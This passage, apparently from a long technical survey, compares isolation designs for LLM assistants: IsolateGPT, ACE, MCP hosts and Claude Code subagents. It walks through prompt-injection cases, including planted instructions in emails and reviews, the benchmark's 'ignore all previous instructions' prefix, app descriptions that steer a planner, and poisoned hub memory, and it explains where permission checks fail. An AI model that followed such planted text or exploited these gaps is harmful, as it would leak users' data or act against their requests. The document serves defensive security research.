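11. The email spoke's operator returns the result to the hub, which tells the user that the email has been sent.

Neither model reads the other app's instructions. Cloud Drive's model needs only the email spoke's request for a file, not the user's original request.

This separation can demand a lot of the user's attention. If the user approves every action individually, sending this email requires at least five approvals: one to share data with the email spoke, three for the exchange, and one to send it. The apps may also need permission to send data to their own servers.

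### What each model reads

The table compares the models' contexts in the two systems. It combines the paper's description with diagrams from Wu and colleagues' conference slides. The operators don't appear because they contain no model.

| Model | Platform text | Apps' instructions | Memory | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VanillaGPT's shared model | General instructions | Every installed app's | One history covering all apps | The user's requests and all apps' outputs |
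| Hub planner | Instructions for making a plan | Descriptions of all available apps | Recent conversation and summaries from all apps | The user's request |
| Email spoke's model | General instructions and the list of functions it can request | The email app's only | The user's history with the email app, plus data from the hub | The user's request, the email app's outputs and Cloud Drive's response |
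| Cloud Drive spoke's model | General instructions and the list of functions it can request | Cloud Drive's only | The user's history with Cloud Drive, plus data from the hub | The email spoke's request and Cloud Drive's outputs |
| Model in a spoke without an app | General instructions and the list of functions it can request | None | Its own history, plus data from the hub | The user's request and any responses from other spokes |

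The planner is the only model in IsolateGPT that reads a description of every app. It needs these descriptions to choose between apps, but one app's text could therefore still affect requests meant for another. The slides describe the planner's information on the tools as "sanitized", and the paper describes the app descriptions as "vetted", presumably meaning that the store has reviewed them.

### What the permission dialog shows

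When one spoke requests another app's help, the user sees a dialog to allow or refuse the request. The dialog also shows whether the hub flagged the request as unexpected. If an app needs data from the hub's memory, the system first shows the data to the user. In the flight booking, the user could then notice that Travel Mate was about to receive details of heart surgery.

The hub bases its warning on the plan it made at the start. In an example from the slides, the user asks for a summary of the latest email, and the plan's only step is to search for that email. Hidden instructions in the email then lead the email spoke's model to request a file with a Social Security number from the user's cloud drive.

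The planner had not read this email when it made the plan, so the planted text couldn't add a step. The request for a file doesn't match the plan, and the dialog warns the user. If the user refuses, the request never reaches the cloud-drive spoke.

The warning would probably be less useful if an app misused a function that the plan includes. Suppose a malicious email app responds to the request for the annual report by trying to fetch a tax return from Cloud Drive. The plan already includes the email app's use of Cloud Drive, so checking only the function would reveal nothing wrong. The user would have to notice the different file name.

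In Wu and colleagues' design, users can give permission once, for a session, or permanently. These permissions cover the choice of an app, exchanges between particular spokes, and data an app sends to outside servers. Users can't give permanent permission for irreversible actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. So a user who permanently lets the email and cloud-drive apps work together still gets a chance to stop an email that contains the wrong file.

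Wu and colleagues call this permission model preliminary. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues later argued that constant permission prompts are incompatible with the automation agents are meant to provide. They surveyed 205 people about sharing data with an assistant and used the answers to build a system that predicts users' decisions. Its predictions were right 85.1% of the time, so about one in seven was wrong.

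### Comparing fares in a spoke without an app

Some requests need several apps that don't need data from each other. To find the cheapest ride, for instance, an assistant has to get fares from two ride-sharing apps, but neither app needs the other's fare. The hub therefore doesn't let the apps interact, and uses a spoke with a model and a memory but no app, which Wu and colleagues call a vanilla spoke.

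The app-free spoke acts as the primary spoke and requests a fare from each ride-sharing spoke. The responses go through the hub as usual, and the app-free spoke's model compares them without any app's instructions in its context.

In a test that Wu, Roesner and colleagues report in *Poster*, Metro Hail charged $51.80 for a trip from Main Street to Elm Avenue, and Quick Ride charged $57. The extra $10 on Metro Hail's fare led VanillaGPT to book Quick Ride, so the user paid $5.20 more than necessary. The isolated system booked Metro Hail.

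In *Traditional computer security principles can help develop secure agentic systems*, Miller reports that Umar Iqbal, one of the system's designers, said malicious instructions from an app can't cross the isolated boundaries. That describes this test fairly but is too strong as a general rule. If Quick Ride's declared response included a free-text comment as well as a number, an instruction could reach the app-free spoke with the user's approval.

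App-free spokes also answer requests that need no app. They can use a general model or a specialised one, such as Med-PaLM for medical questions. The system can also start a spoke in a private mode that excludes any earlier conversation, much like a private browser window.

### The symptom query in isolation

When the user complained of fatigue and persistent pain, VanillaGPT mixed a story with a diagnosis. In IsolateGPT, the planner selected Symptom Solver for the same query, and the hub's operator passed the query to that app's spoke. The model's context there included Symptom Solver's instruction to be objective and factual, but not Creative Muse's instruction to treat every query as a story prompt. The model planned a diagnosis and listed possible conditions, including chronic fatigue syndrome and fibromyalgia.

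Creative Muse's spoke didn't contribute to the answer. The planner still had its description, however, and could have taken the word "every" literally and sent the query to that spoke. The planner chose correctly in this demonstration, but one query doesn't show how reliably it would do so.

In a shared context, the response can depend on the instructions of all *n* installed apps. Inside the spoke for app *i*, it depends on fewer things:

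y = f(Dᵢ, q, m)

Here *y* is the response, Dᵢ is the instructions of app *i*, *q* is the query, and *m* is everything else the spoke receives or remembers, such as data from the hub and responses from other spokes. As in the earlier formula, *f* gives the probabilities of different responses.

The choice of app still depends on all of them:

i = g(D₁, …, Dₙ, q)

The planner also reads the earlier conversation, which this formula leaves out for simplicity.

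The instructions of another app, Dⱼ, don't appear in the first formula, so they can affect the response only by changing which app the planner picks or by changing *m*. If removing Creative Muse changes neither, the probability of each possible diagnosis stays exactly the same. This follows from the model's input, so a tester doesn't need hundreds of runs to establish it.

In the earlier invented test, sharing a context with Creative Muse cut Symptom Solver's factual answers from 98% to 60%. Suppose that in an isolated system the planner picks Symptom Solver 97% of the time and otherwise picks Creative Muse, which always writes a story. Then 0.97 × 0.98, or about 95%, of answers are factual. Creative Muse still lowers the share by 3 percentage points, compared with 38 in the shared context, but only because the planner sometimes picks it instead of Symptom Solver.

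In a shared context, the model has to reconcile "be imaginative" with "be factual" while it writes the answer. IsolateGPT avoids this by having the planner choose between the apps, so that only the chosen app's instructions apply inside its spoke. This limits the scope of each app's instructions, which a fixed ranking can't do.

But a wrong choice has a larger effect on the answer. If the planner sent the symptom query to Creative Muse, the user would get a story with no diagnosis. That might be less dangerous than a story with one plausible remark about stress, because the user could tell at once that something had gone wrong. The opposite mistake would also be obvious, since a novelist who asked for a scene about an exhausted detective would get a list of medical conditions.

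Isolation also makes testing more manageable. For requests that involve one app, a platform could test each app by itself instead of testing every pair. It would still have to test the planner with many apps available, because adding one app can change which of the others the planner picks.

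## What isolation gained and cost in tests

The fare comparison and the symptom query each show isolation working in a single case. Wu and colleagues also compared IsolateGPT with VanillaGPT on larger sets of attacks and ordinary tasks, and measured the extra time and money isolation required. The two systems have the same features, so differences between them should come mainly from isolation. Both used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the results may not carry over to current models.

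### The 1,598 attacks

Most of the attacks came from a benchmark that Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *InjecAgent*. Each test begins with a harmless request that leads the assistant to read text an outsider could have written. In one, the user asks whether a dentist has good reviews on a health app. One review contains an instruction to book an appointment, and the attack succeeds if the model books one.

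Zhan and colleagues drafted 17 requests and 62 planted instructions with GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. Combining every request with every instruction gave 1,054 tests. Thirty of the instructions cause direct harm, such as unlocking the user's front door or transferring money. The other 32 steal data and count as successful only if the model both retrieves the data and sends it to the attacker.

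Wu and colleagues used the benchmark's "enhanced" version, in which the planted text starts with a command to ignore all previous instructions. The original tests only covered data held by apps, so they added 544 attacks on data in the assistant's own memory, for a total of 1,598 attacks.

In each of these attacks, a tool's output contains text meant to make the model take an action the user didn't request. The benchmark doesn't include app descriptions that change a rival's fare, or messages that send a later hotel search to the wrong city. Zhan and colleagues also acknowledge that the planted text stands alone, whereas a real attacker might hide an instruction inside a genuine review.

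### Successful attacks and permission dialogs

In VanillaGPT, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. In IsolateGPT, 7.6% led to a permission dialog, each with a warning. The table groups the paper's nine categories into three, with averages weighted by the number of attacks.

| Type of attack | Number | Succeeded in VanillaGPT | Led to a dialog in IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing harm through another app | 510 | 23% | 6% |
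| Stealing data from another app | 544 | 34% | 15% |
| Stealing data from the assistant's memory | 544 | 3% | 2% |
| All | 1,598 | 20.2% | 7.6% |

The 20.2% for VanillaGPT counts attacks that had already done their damage, while the 7.6% for IsolateGPT counts attacks that had only reached the point where a user could approve or refuse them. It would therefore be wrong to say that isolation cut the success rate to 7.6%, or to zero.

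The actual success rate would depend on how often users approve requests that carry a warning. If they approved one in ten, at most 0.76% of the attacks would succeed. If they approved all of them, up to 7.6% could succeed, or about 122 attacks, compared with about 323 in VanillaGPT. Data theft would often need a second approval, because sending an email is irreversible.

Wu and colleagues didn't test any users. Their instructions for reproducing the case studies assume that people refuse requests that carry a warning, but someone who has already clicked through several dialogs to send one email may approve them anyway. The attack test also can't show how often legitimate requests trigger the same warning, and users would probably learn to ignore it if it often appeared without good reason.

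Still, even a user who approved every request would have been safer with IsolateGPT in this test, because many attacks that worked in VanillaGPT never produced one. Wu and colleagues don't explain why. One possible reason is that a spoke has to go through the hub to use another app, and the planted text, written for an ordinary assistant, doesn't include that step.

The added attacks lower both averages. On the original 1,054 tests alone, about 29% succeeded in VanillaGPT and about 11% led to a dialog in IsolateGPT. Wu and colleagues attribute the low rates for the assistant's memory mainly to the benchmark's prompts, which may describe data differently from how the memory stores it. An attacker who knew how the memory stores data might do more damage.

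The choice of model can also greatly affect how often attacks succeed. In the enhanced tests by Zhan and colleagues, attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time against GPT-4 when a prompt explained how to use the tools, but 7.1% of the time against a version trained to call them. Neither version was isolated. These rates exclude invalid outputs, so they aren't directly comparable with VanillaGPT's, but they suggest that a different model could have changed that baseline considerably.

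Newer models are still vulnerable to such attacks. *INFUSE* (2026) reports 41,824 attack runs on 19 models. A substantial share succeeded, and greater capability alone did not make a model robust.

### A less favourable test

Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, built their own version of IsolateGPT and tested it with GPT-4o, a newer model. They used 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that covers work such as messaging, banking and travel planning. At least one attack succeeded on 72% of the tasks with isolation and on 81% without it. They counted any attack that triggered an alert as failed, because the user might refuse.

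This gain is much smaller than the one Wu and colleagues found, partly because the test was broader and included many attacks that stayed inside one app. For example, a stranger can put an instruction in the subject line of a bank transfer, and the banking app that reads it can also send money. IsolateGPT has no boundary between reading transfers and sending money within the same app, and its designers never claimed to stop attacks of this kind.

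Kim and colleagues also planted false information and phishing links that contained no instructions. The isolated version raised only four alerts across the 97 tasks. An assistant that copies a false claim from a web page into an email may be doing what the plan called for.

On a second benchmark, attacks succeeded on 16 of 19 tasks with isolation and on all 19 without it. The assistant there had only one tool, a command line, so separating apps could not have helped much.

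Isolation may also have made the assistant less useful in this test. The isolated version completed about 10% of the AgentDojo tasks without a successful attack, compared with 12% for the ordinary version, even though attacks succeeded on fewer of the isolated version's tasks. Some of the apparent protection may therefore come from tasks that the isolated version failed to complete anyway. Kim and colleagues were promoting a competing system and didn't run the original code, so this is weaker evidence than a direct replication. It is still a reason not to assume that the 7.6% figure applies to other kinds of attack.

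Stricter designs can block more attacks. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) reports that its system never called an attacker's app in the original 1,054 tests, although it completed only 75.2% of the users' tasks.

### Equal scores on ordinary tasks

To test whether isolation made the assistant less capable, Wu and colleagues gave both systems 103 harmless queries from LangChain, a company that makes software for building LLM applications. The single-app task was to copy text with a typing app. Another set of queries came with 26 typing apps, one for each letter, and a single answer could require up to 13 of them.

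The tasks that required apps to work together were more realistic. They involved looking up information across three related tables, according to *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024), which used the same set. In the last set, the model had to extract details from emails without using any apps.

| Type of query | Queries | VanillaGPT | IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
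| One app, correct final answers | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Several apps, correct final answers | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Collaborating apps, correct final answers | 21 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Collaborating apps, correct steps | 21 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| No app, similarity to the expected text | 42 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

A score of 0.95 means each system got 20 of the 21 collaboration answers right. The scores for individual steps were lower because the systems sometimes called an app twice, called apps in an unexpected order, or worked something out without the intended app, though they usually still reached the right answer.

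This is good evidence that messages can pass through the hub without ruining the result, but weaker evidence that isolation never reduces quality. One more wrong answer would have lowered the collaboration score by almost five points, so the test could easily have missed a modest difference. The typing tasks were too easy to show a difference between the systems, since both got everything right. A letter-typing app also needs very little of the earlier conversation, which is what an isolated app is most likely to lack.

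### How much longer it took

IsolateGPT was slower in every group. These are the mean times to produce a complete answer.

| Type of query | VanillaGPT | IsolateGPT | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One app | 32.0 s | 39.2 s | 22% |
| Several apps | 30.3 s | 65.3 s | 116% |
| Collaborating apps | 24.7 s | 49.3 s | 99% |
| No app | 19.5 s | 21.4 s | 10% |

The paper's headline figure is more favorable, with overhead under 30% for 75.73% of the queries. That figure is a share of queries, and 62 of the 103 used one app or none. Average increases were small in those groups, while the 41 queries that used several apps took about twice as long on average.

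However, the 75.73% of queries that took less than 30% longer amount to 78 queries, and only 62 queries (60% of the total) were simpler ones. At least 16 multi-app queries must therefore have stayed under 30% too, though the published averages don't show which ones. Even collaboration queries with fewer than three apps took about twice as long on average with isolation. The whole set took about 56% longer to run.

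*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, still gives the overhead as under 30% on most tested queries. That is accurate, but the doubling is a better guide for someone who mainly wants apps to work together.

Model calls took almost all the time. In the single-app test, planning took 2.8 seconds in IsolateGPT's hub and another 34.0 seconds in the spoke, while running the app took 0.002 seconds. For queries that used several apps, planning and retrieving memory in the spokes accounted for about 80% of the extra time, and the same work in the hub for 17%.

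Planning is slow because the hub's planner goes through every available app, and each spoke's model goes through every available function. Wu and colleagues also started every spoke from scratch for each measurement. They suggest keeping spokes running, giving each one a shorter list of functions, and doing some of the planning and memory retrieval in parallel. These changes would probably help, but they didn't measure how much time each would save.

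The apps in the typing tests did almost no work. An airline search might take several seconds in either system, so the same added delay would be a smaller percentage of the total time.

Permission dialogs, however, would add to the delay. Wu and colleagues had the system approve every request automatically, so their times don't include reading dialogs. Emailing a file from cloud storage can take five approvals. At five seconds each, those would add 25 seconds, about as much as isolation itself added to the average collaboration query.

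### How much more it cost

IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run as VanillaGPT. Wu and colleagues calculated this from only about ten queries, 10% of the benchmark. The ratio might have been higher if the sample had included more collaboration tasks, or lower with more email extraction.

Prices have fallen since the tests, and an August 2024 version of GPT-4o already cost about a twelfth as much as the GPT-4 version they used. Cheaper models make the extra cost of isolation easier to accept, but they don't change the ratio between the isolated and non-isolated systems' costs, because the isolated system still makes extra model calls.

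In later measurements of related designs, the overhead depended heavily on the details. Kim and colleagues' system keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans and acts, and sends that text to a second model with fewer permissions. On AgentDojo, this raised the average time from 5.5 to 8.9 seconds and the cost by 88%. On the command-line tasks, the time roughly tripled and the cost nearly quadrupled, partly because the first model kept trying new commands when the second couldn't answer its question.

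*IPIGuard* (2025) describes a system that plans its tool calls in advance, and reports that it used about twice as many tokens as an undefended assistant. In a comparison of several defences, *AttriGuard* (2026) found that the same system took ten to a hundred times as long as an undefended assistant. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies used different attacks and measured different things. Anyone deciding whether isolation is practical would need to time the system they plan to use on the requests they expect.

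### The missing test of honest apps

None of these tests measured interference between honest apps. The attacks all had a hostile author, and the ordinary tasks used apps whose instructions didn't conflict. Wu and colleagues offer only two demonstrations of conflict between honest apps: the symptom query and the flight booking that included the user's medical history. The tests don't show how often such conflicts occur in a shared context, or how many of them isolation prevents.

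Researchers could test for interference with existing methods by taking real pairs of apps from a public directory and running the same requests with each app alone, with both in one context, and with both isolated. Drops in quality between the first two conditions would show how often the apps interfere, and the isolated results would show how much of that loss isolation recovers. Using real apps would matter because instructions written to clash would make the problem look more common than it is.

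The same experiment could record how often the planner sends a request to the wrong app, which Wu and colleagues don't report separately. Their typing test offered the planner 26 apps, but each typed a different letter, so their functions didn't overlap. Choosing the right app would be much harder in a catalogue with Gmail, Outlook and dozens of other overlapping apps.

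## Where conflict comes back in an isolated system

Separate spokes keep Creative Muse's instructions out of a diagnosis, but the apps in an isolated system still share a planner, which reads all their descriptions, and a hub, which stores what they return. Two apps may also use the same calendar, and the same user answers every app's permission dialogs.

### When the planner picks the wrong app

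If the planner chooses the wrong app, that app fully controls the answer and gets any data the user agrees to share. If an app's overbroad description leads the planner to find only that app suitable, the system doesn't ask the user to choose, so a badly written app can take requests unnoticed even if it isn't malicious.

A dishonest developer can do this deliberately. When Li and colleagues tested the public code of IsolateGPT with the two ride-sharing apps, the user asked for fares from both by name. Quick Ride's description led the planner to leave out Metro Hail, so the user saw only Quick Ride's fare of $54, with no notice that Metro Hail was missing.

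The vetting that Wu and colleagues rely on would probably catch a description that openly excludes a competitor, but an honest description that claims too much is harder to catch. The hub's warnings also depend on the plan, so if a description gets an unnecessary app into the plan, the hub may not treat a later request to use that app as unexpected.

### When a result reaches another model

Li and colleagues also demonstrated two failures caused by an app's output. In one, Quick Ride's output made the system abandon the task before calling Metro Hail, and the user got a vague message about a technical error. In the other, Metro Hail returned a fare of $54, but the system told the user the fare was $85.

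In the earlier test, isolation protected Metro Hail's fare because the malicious instruction was in Quick Ride's description, which only Quick Ride's own model used while fetching its fare. In the new test, the instruction was in Quick Ride's result, which went to a model that handled both fares.

Li and colleagues, who were presenting a competing system, show one example of each failure and give no success rates. Their examples still show that the implementation could let one app alter or suppress another's result.

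### Does a model run the hub?

The two papers give different accounts of which component read Quick Ride's result. Wu and colleagues say the hub's operator follows fixed rules and contains no language model, but Li and colleagues describe an "execution manager" in the hub that contains one. They say the system keeps only a list of apps from the planner's detailed plan. The manager's model picks an app from the list, reads its raw output, then picks the next, until it judges the task complete.

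Part of the disagreement may be about terminology. In the design by Wu and colleagues, a model also requests the two fares and compares them, but it runs in a spoke without an app. That spoke does much of what Li and colleagues say the manager does.

The location matters because a response has to pass a format check and get the user's consent before it reaches the app-free spoke. Li and colleagues, however, say the manager received outputs without any verification. They tested the public code, which may be simpler than the published design, though neither paper confirms that it is.

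If the code skips the format check, both failures are partly due to the implementation, because the check would have rejected an instruction in a fare field declared as a number. If the field were free text, the published design would also let an instruction through unless the user refused the message.

### What the hub remembers

The hub's memory holds summaries that a language model writes from the user's exchanges with every app. The planner reads these summaries when it handles a new request, so an app's reply can affect requests made long after the app has finished.

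Suppose an attractions app replies that the user's trip is now to Osaka, and the hub saves Osaka as the destination. When the user later asks for hotels, the hub may offer that destination to the hotel app. The result would be the same as in the attack on ChatGPT, even though the two apps never shared a context. The user could notice the mistake in the dialog that requests permission to share the data, but no dialog appears when the planner reads the summaries.

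Honest apps could cause similar trouble. If a calendar app reports its entries in London time, the summary might say that the user prefers London time, and a flight app might then receive that as a preference.

Wu and colleagues describe the data in the hub's memory as vetted but don't explain how the vetting works. They reset the system after each attack, so their attack tests couldn't have revealed a delayed effect.

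Wang and colleagues raise the possibility of checking where information came from before saving it to memory. The hub could then record that Osaka came from the attractions app, and ask the user before treating it as a preference.

### Two apps, one calendar

Isolation can also create conflicts that a shared context might have prevented. Suppose a user connects a meeting scheduler and a travel app to the same calendar. The scheduler finds that Tuesday afternoon is free and suggests a meeting, but the travel app then adds a flight that afternoon. When the user accepts the suggestion, the scheduler's model still has the old calendar in memory and books the meeting during the flight.

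A shared model would have had the flight booking in its context and might have detected the clash, though it could still have made a mistake, as in the earlier case of the two calendars. Rereading the calendar just before booking would help, but it would be more reliable for the calendar service to reject any change based on an outdated copy. The same rule would stop two apps from overwriting each other's edits to a file.

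A shared calendar can also carry text between apps. If the travel app puts an instruction in an event description, the scheduler's model may read it when the scheduler next opens the calendar. The text passes through the calendar service instead of being sent as a message between spokes, so the hub cannot check its format or ask the user about it.

### Too many permission dialogs

With several of these weaknesses, the user has to catch the problem. Emailing a file from cloud storage takes at least five approvals, so ten such emails would take at least 50. If the user lets the email and storage apps work together for the whole session, the total falls to about 21. But the hub then passes messages between those apps without asking for approval, so the user won't see an instruction hidden in a message.

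In Wu and colleagues' permission model, a session lasts until the system shuts down, which could be a long time for an assistant that is always running. Permanent permission saves more effort, but Wu and colleagues warn that an app may later be hacked or turn malicious.

The rule against permanent permission for irreversible actions has a gap, because app developers can specify which of their apps' actions are irreversible. If a developer forgets to list one and no reviewer notices, the user may lose the last chance to stop that action.

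Li and colleagues consider this reliance on the user one of IsolateGPT's limitations. Their system, ACE (Abstract-Concrete-Execute), moves most of the decisions to a stage before any app runs.

### How ACE plans before reading any app's text

ACE handles a request in four stages.

**Abstract plan.** A model reads the user's request and, if necessary, a short description of the setting from a trusted source. It doesn't see which apps the user has installed. It invents the apps it would need, called abstract apps, and specifies the type of data that each one takes and returns. It then writes a short program that uses them. A program for comparing fares might look like this, in simplified form:

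```
metro = MetroHailFare("Main Street", "Elm Avenue")
quick = QuickRideFare("Main Street", "Elm Avenue")
display(metro, quick)
```

The program can include loops and conditions, but it can use only a small subset of Python, which makes it easier to analyse automatically.

ACE matches each abstract app in the plan to an installed app. It first discards installed apps whose descriptions aren't similar enough to the abstract app's. A model then judges separately whether each remaining app can do the abstract app's job. Quick Ride's description isn't in the context when the model judges Metro Hail, so an instruction in that description to exclude Metro Hail can't affect the judgment.

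If several apps fit, ACE prefers the combination with fewer privileges, such as access to files or the network, and breaks ties at random. Random choice is a poor way to pick between a work and a personal email account, and IsolateGPT would ask the user instead.

**Data check.** The user labels the request and the sources of data, for example as medical, financial or personal. Each app has clearance for certain labels. An app *f* may receive the inputs x₁ to xₙ only if

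L(x₁) ∪ … ∪ L(xₙ) ⊆ C(f)

where L(x) is the set of labels on an input and C(f) is the set of labels the app has clearance for. Suppose Travel Mate has clearance only for personal data. A plan that sends it the user's name and details of heart surgery fails the check, because the combined labels are {personal, medical}. ACE then looks for another match and stops with an error if it finds none.

The check also covers indirect leaks. If a program does one thing when a secret value is 0 and another when it is 1, the result reveals the secret even though the program never copies it. ACE therefore gives the result the secret's label as well. But the check can't detect leaks of data the user hasn't labelled. Li and colleagues also say they can't formally guarantee that it catches every leak, because Python's behaviour is so complex.

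ACE isolates execution by running the program and each app in separate containers, which are restricted software environments. A coordinator that follows fixed rules passes each app the data it needs and checks the type of the data the app returns. That output becomes a value in the program, and no model reads it to decide what to do next.

This stopped all three failures. When Quick Ride returned a sentence instead of a fare, ACE reported an error for Quick Ride and still displayed Metro Hail's fare of $51.40.

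### What ACE gained and cost

In the InjecAgent tests, ACE never called the attacker's app with any model that Li and colleagues tried. By comparison, 7% of these attacks succeeded against a small model trained to tell instructions from data. ACE's result follows almost directly from its design, because ACE completes its plan before the planted text arrives. The tests count only calls to the attacker's app, so they wouldn't detect false information from an app that was already in the plan.

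ACE was less reliable at finishing the user's task. The share of tasks in which it called the right app without an error ranged from 60.2% with Qwen 2.5 to 85.3% with a combination of GPT-4o and o3-mini. (The figure of 75.2% given earlier comes from the 2025 version of the paper.)

The models failed at different stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the right app in only 66.6% of tasks, but 91.2% of those apps then ran successfully. Qwen found the right app in 87.9% of tasks, but only 68.5% ran successfully. One possible cause of such errors is that the abstract app and the real one take different inputs.

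On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, ACE called an attacker's app in 3 of 2,000 trials. It did so because the app's description suited the request, not because of the planted text, so Li and colleagues reasonably don't count these cases as security failures. But these cases show that ACE still depends on descriptions, so an app with a broad and appealing one could be chosen over its competitors, even though it couldn't exclude them.

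Li and colleagues also tested ACE on the LangChain tasks that Wu and colleagues had used to test IsolateGPT. These are ACE's results with GPT-4.1, including the average time and cost per query.

| Task | Correct results | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing with one app | 95.0% | 11.7 s | $0.01 |
| Typing with 26 apps | 80.0% | 21.0 s | $0.27 |
| Looking up related data | 85.7% | 14.7 s | $0.10 |

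IsolateGPT scored 100%, 100% and 95% with a much older model. The scoring may differ slightly, but planning without knowing the installed apps probably reduced ACE's accuracy somewhat.

Li and colleagues point out that ACE was faster, comparing its 21.0 seconds on the 26-app task with 126.7 seconds for IsolateGPT. But 126.7 seconds is IsolateGPT's average for the two queries that used the most apps, and its average for the whole set was 65.3 seconds. The systems also used different models, so these times don't show which design is inherently faster.

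The 26-app task had the highest overhead because of matching. ACE may have to compare every abstract app with every installed one, so matching 10 abstract apps against 26 installed apps could take up to 260 comparisons.

### Can a fixed rule check what an app returns?

Wang and colleagues argue that even ideal isolation leaves a weakness where an app's output re-enters a context that the rest of the system uses. They imagine a version of ChatGPT in which each app has its own context and a mediator checks everything it sends back to the main conversation. In their view, no fixed rule can check this output reliably if it is in ordinary language.

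An operating system can check a message between two programs by its type, its sender and the sender's permissions, without understanding the contents. But suppose a hotel app returns a list of hotels in Osaka with a note that the user prefers Osaka for all future searches. The note could be a harmless explanation or an attempt to redirect later requests. A rule strict enough to block it would also block many useful remarks.

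Telling the two apart requires understanding what the note means, which in practice requires another language model. That model has to read the note to check it, and the note may then influence its decision. An operating system doesn't have this problem because it can pass a message along without acting on its contents.

In support, Wang and colleagues cite a mathematical proof that some prompt can bring out any behaviour a model has any chance of showing. They also cite a comparison of ten defences on ten models, in which no defence reliably prevented prompt injection. The proof doesn't show that such prompts are easy to find, so a model that checks returned text could still stop many attacks.

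The argument is strongest for free text that a model has to interpret. A simple program can check a number, a date or an item from a fixed list, as it can in messages between spokes. Wang and colleagues also suggest restricting formats, or having developers declare what each result is for, for example that a list of hotels is only for display.

Typed outputs have two limits. A type check can't verify that a value is true, so Quick Ride could still return a fare lower than the one it will charge. And many apps are useful because they return text, such as emails or restaurant reviews, which can't be reduced to a number or a list.

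A plan fixed in advance can make some of this checking unnecessary. For example, ACE can pass a review from an app straight to the screen without any model reading it. If the plan includes summarizing an email, a hidden instruction might distort the summary, but it couldn't add a step that sends the user's files to a stranger. Wang and colleagues are right that the content of returned text remains a risk, but that text doesn't have to control what the system does next.

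### When the next step depends on the answer

A fixed plan can still respond to what an app returns if the planner anticipated it. In one of ACE's test tasks, the user asks whether Bob and Alice live in the same city. The plan looks up each person's ID, then the location for that ID, then the city for that location, and compares the two cities. It also includes a branch in case no one is called Bob. Such tasks were difficult for ACE, which got 66.7% to 85.7% of them right, depending on the models.

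Some requests can't be planned this way. If the user asks the assistant to read Anna's email and do what it says, the steps are in the email. A follow-up such as "book the second one" has a similar problem, because the planner needs to know what an app returned earlier. Li and colleagues designed ACE for single requests and left longer conversations to future work.

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) calls a plan made once at the start "inherently brittle" because a step may fail or an early result may make later steps pointless. One remedy is to write more branches into the plan in advance. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) notes that researchers have so far applied fixed plans only in simple settings with a small, known set of actions.

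That description seems slightly out of date, because *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the approach to agents that operate ordinary software through its screen. Their plans averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 tool calls for plans in AgentDojo. Weaker models often left out the branches needed when the screen showed something unexpected. More branches also create a new risk called branch steering, in which untrusted content makes the system take a legitimate branch that is wrong for the task.

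The other remedy is to let the planner revise its plan after seeing some results, which lets those results influence the planner. *Kaer* (2026) tests a system that replans only when a step fails. This limits the planner's exposure to untrusted text, but the system may not detect an incomplete plan. In one task, the plan left out some necessary data sources, yet every step reported success, so the system never replanned.

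Adding a language model to check the output of apparently successful steps helped the system complete more tasks. But that model has to read the untrusted text to judge it, which is the weakness Wang and colleagues describe.

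## Separate contexts and other limits in current products

IsolateGPT and ACE are research systems. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer products with some of the same parts, such as model calls with their own contexts, but the companies present these parts mainly as a way to handle long tasks. How well the products isolate apps from each other depends on settings that many users will never change.

### What MCP keeps apart

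The Model Context Protocol already separates servers in one respect. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, describes a host, which is the assistant's own software, and a set of clients inside it that each communicate with exactly one server. One design principle is that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers.

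This keeps the flight app's server from reading the user's appointments on the calendar app's server. But the specification also makes the host responsible for combining context from all the clients. With these two apps, the process would look like this:

1. The host creates one client for the flight server and another for the calendar server.
2. Each server sends its tool descriptions to its own client, and neither server sees the other's.
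3. The host puts both sets of descriptions into one context.
4. The model reads the calendar app's rule about "all times" and may apply it to a list of flights.

The connections stay separate, but the apps interfere with each other inside the host. Personal data can also pass between apps through the host, as it did when the flight booking included information about the user's heart surgery.

The specification leaves interactions between servers under the host's control, so a host could give each server's tools a separate context and still follow it. The company that builds the assistant has to provide this isolated execution.

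### Delegating to a subagent

A subagent is a separate model call that carries out part of a task for the main model. It has its own context, instructions and tools, and returns a result when it finishes. The arrangement resembles a hub with spokes, except that a language model writes and reads the messages at the hub. According to Willison (2026), coding agents widely supported subagents by March 2026.

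In Claude Code, the main model decides when to delegate by comparing the task with the subagents' descriptions. It then writes a message summarising the task. According to Anthropic, an ordinary subagent starts with this message and its own system prompt. It normally also receives the project's instruction files, a snapshot of the code's state, and any skills its author chose to preload. It doesn't receive the earlier conversation or the files the main model has read. The main conversation gets only the subagent's final report, so long search results and tool outputs stay out of it.

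However, a fresh context doesn't necessarily separate apps. Claude Code's subagents inherit the main conversation's MCP tools by default, so a subagent with both flight and calendar tools could misapply the time zone rule just as the main model could.

Claude Code also has a kind of subagent called a fork, which starts with a copy of the entire conversation and the same system prompt and tools. A fork keeps its tool calls out of the main conversation, but any app instruction affecting the main model also affects the fork. Recent versions let Claude start forks on its own unless the user turns this off.

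### Attaching one app to one subagent

Claude Code lets the user confine an app to a subagent by defining the app's MCP server in the subagent's file. Claude Code connects the server when the subagent starts and disconnects it when the subagent finishes. The main conversation never receives the server's tool descriptions. The subagent still inherits the tools of other servers, so the user has to exclude those separately.

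Excluding one MCP server's tools can also exclude another's, because Claude Code matches the beginnings of tool names. For example, an entry that excludes a server called `reports` also excludes one called `reports__v2`, since the full names of both servers' tools begin with `mcp__reports__`.

Which app the user confines also matters. Suppose Symptom Solver runs in a subagent while Creative Muse stays in the main conversation. The main model writes the task message and the final answer with Creative Muse's instruction in its context, so the user might still get a story. Moving Creative Muse to its own subagent would protect the diagnosis better, because the main model would no longer have that instruction in its context.

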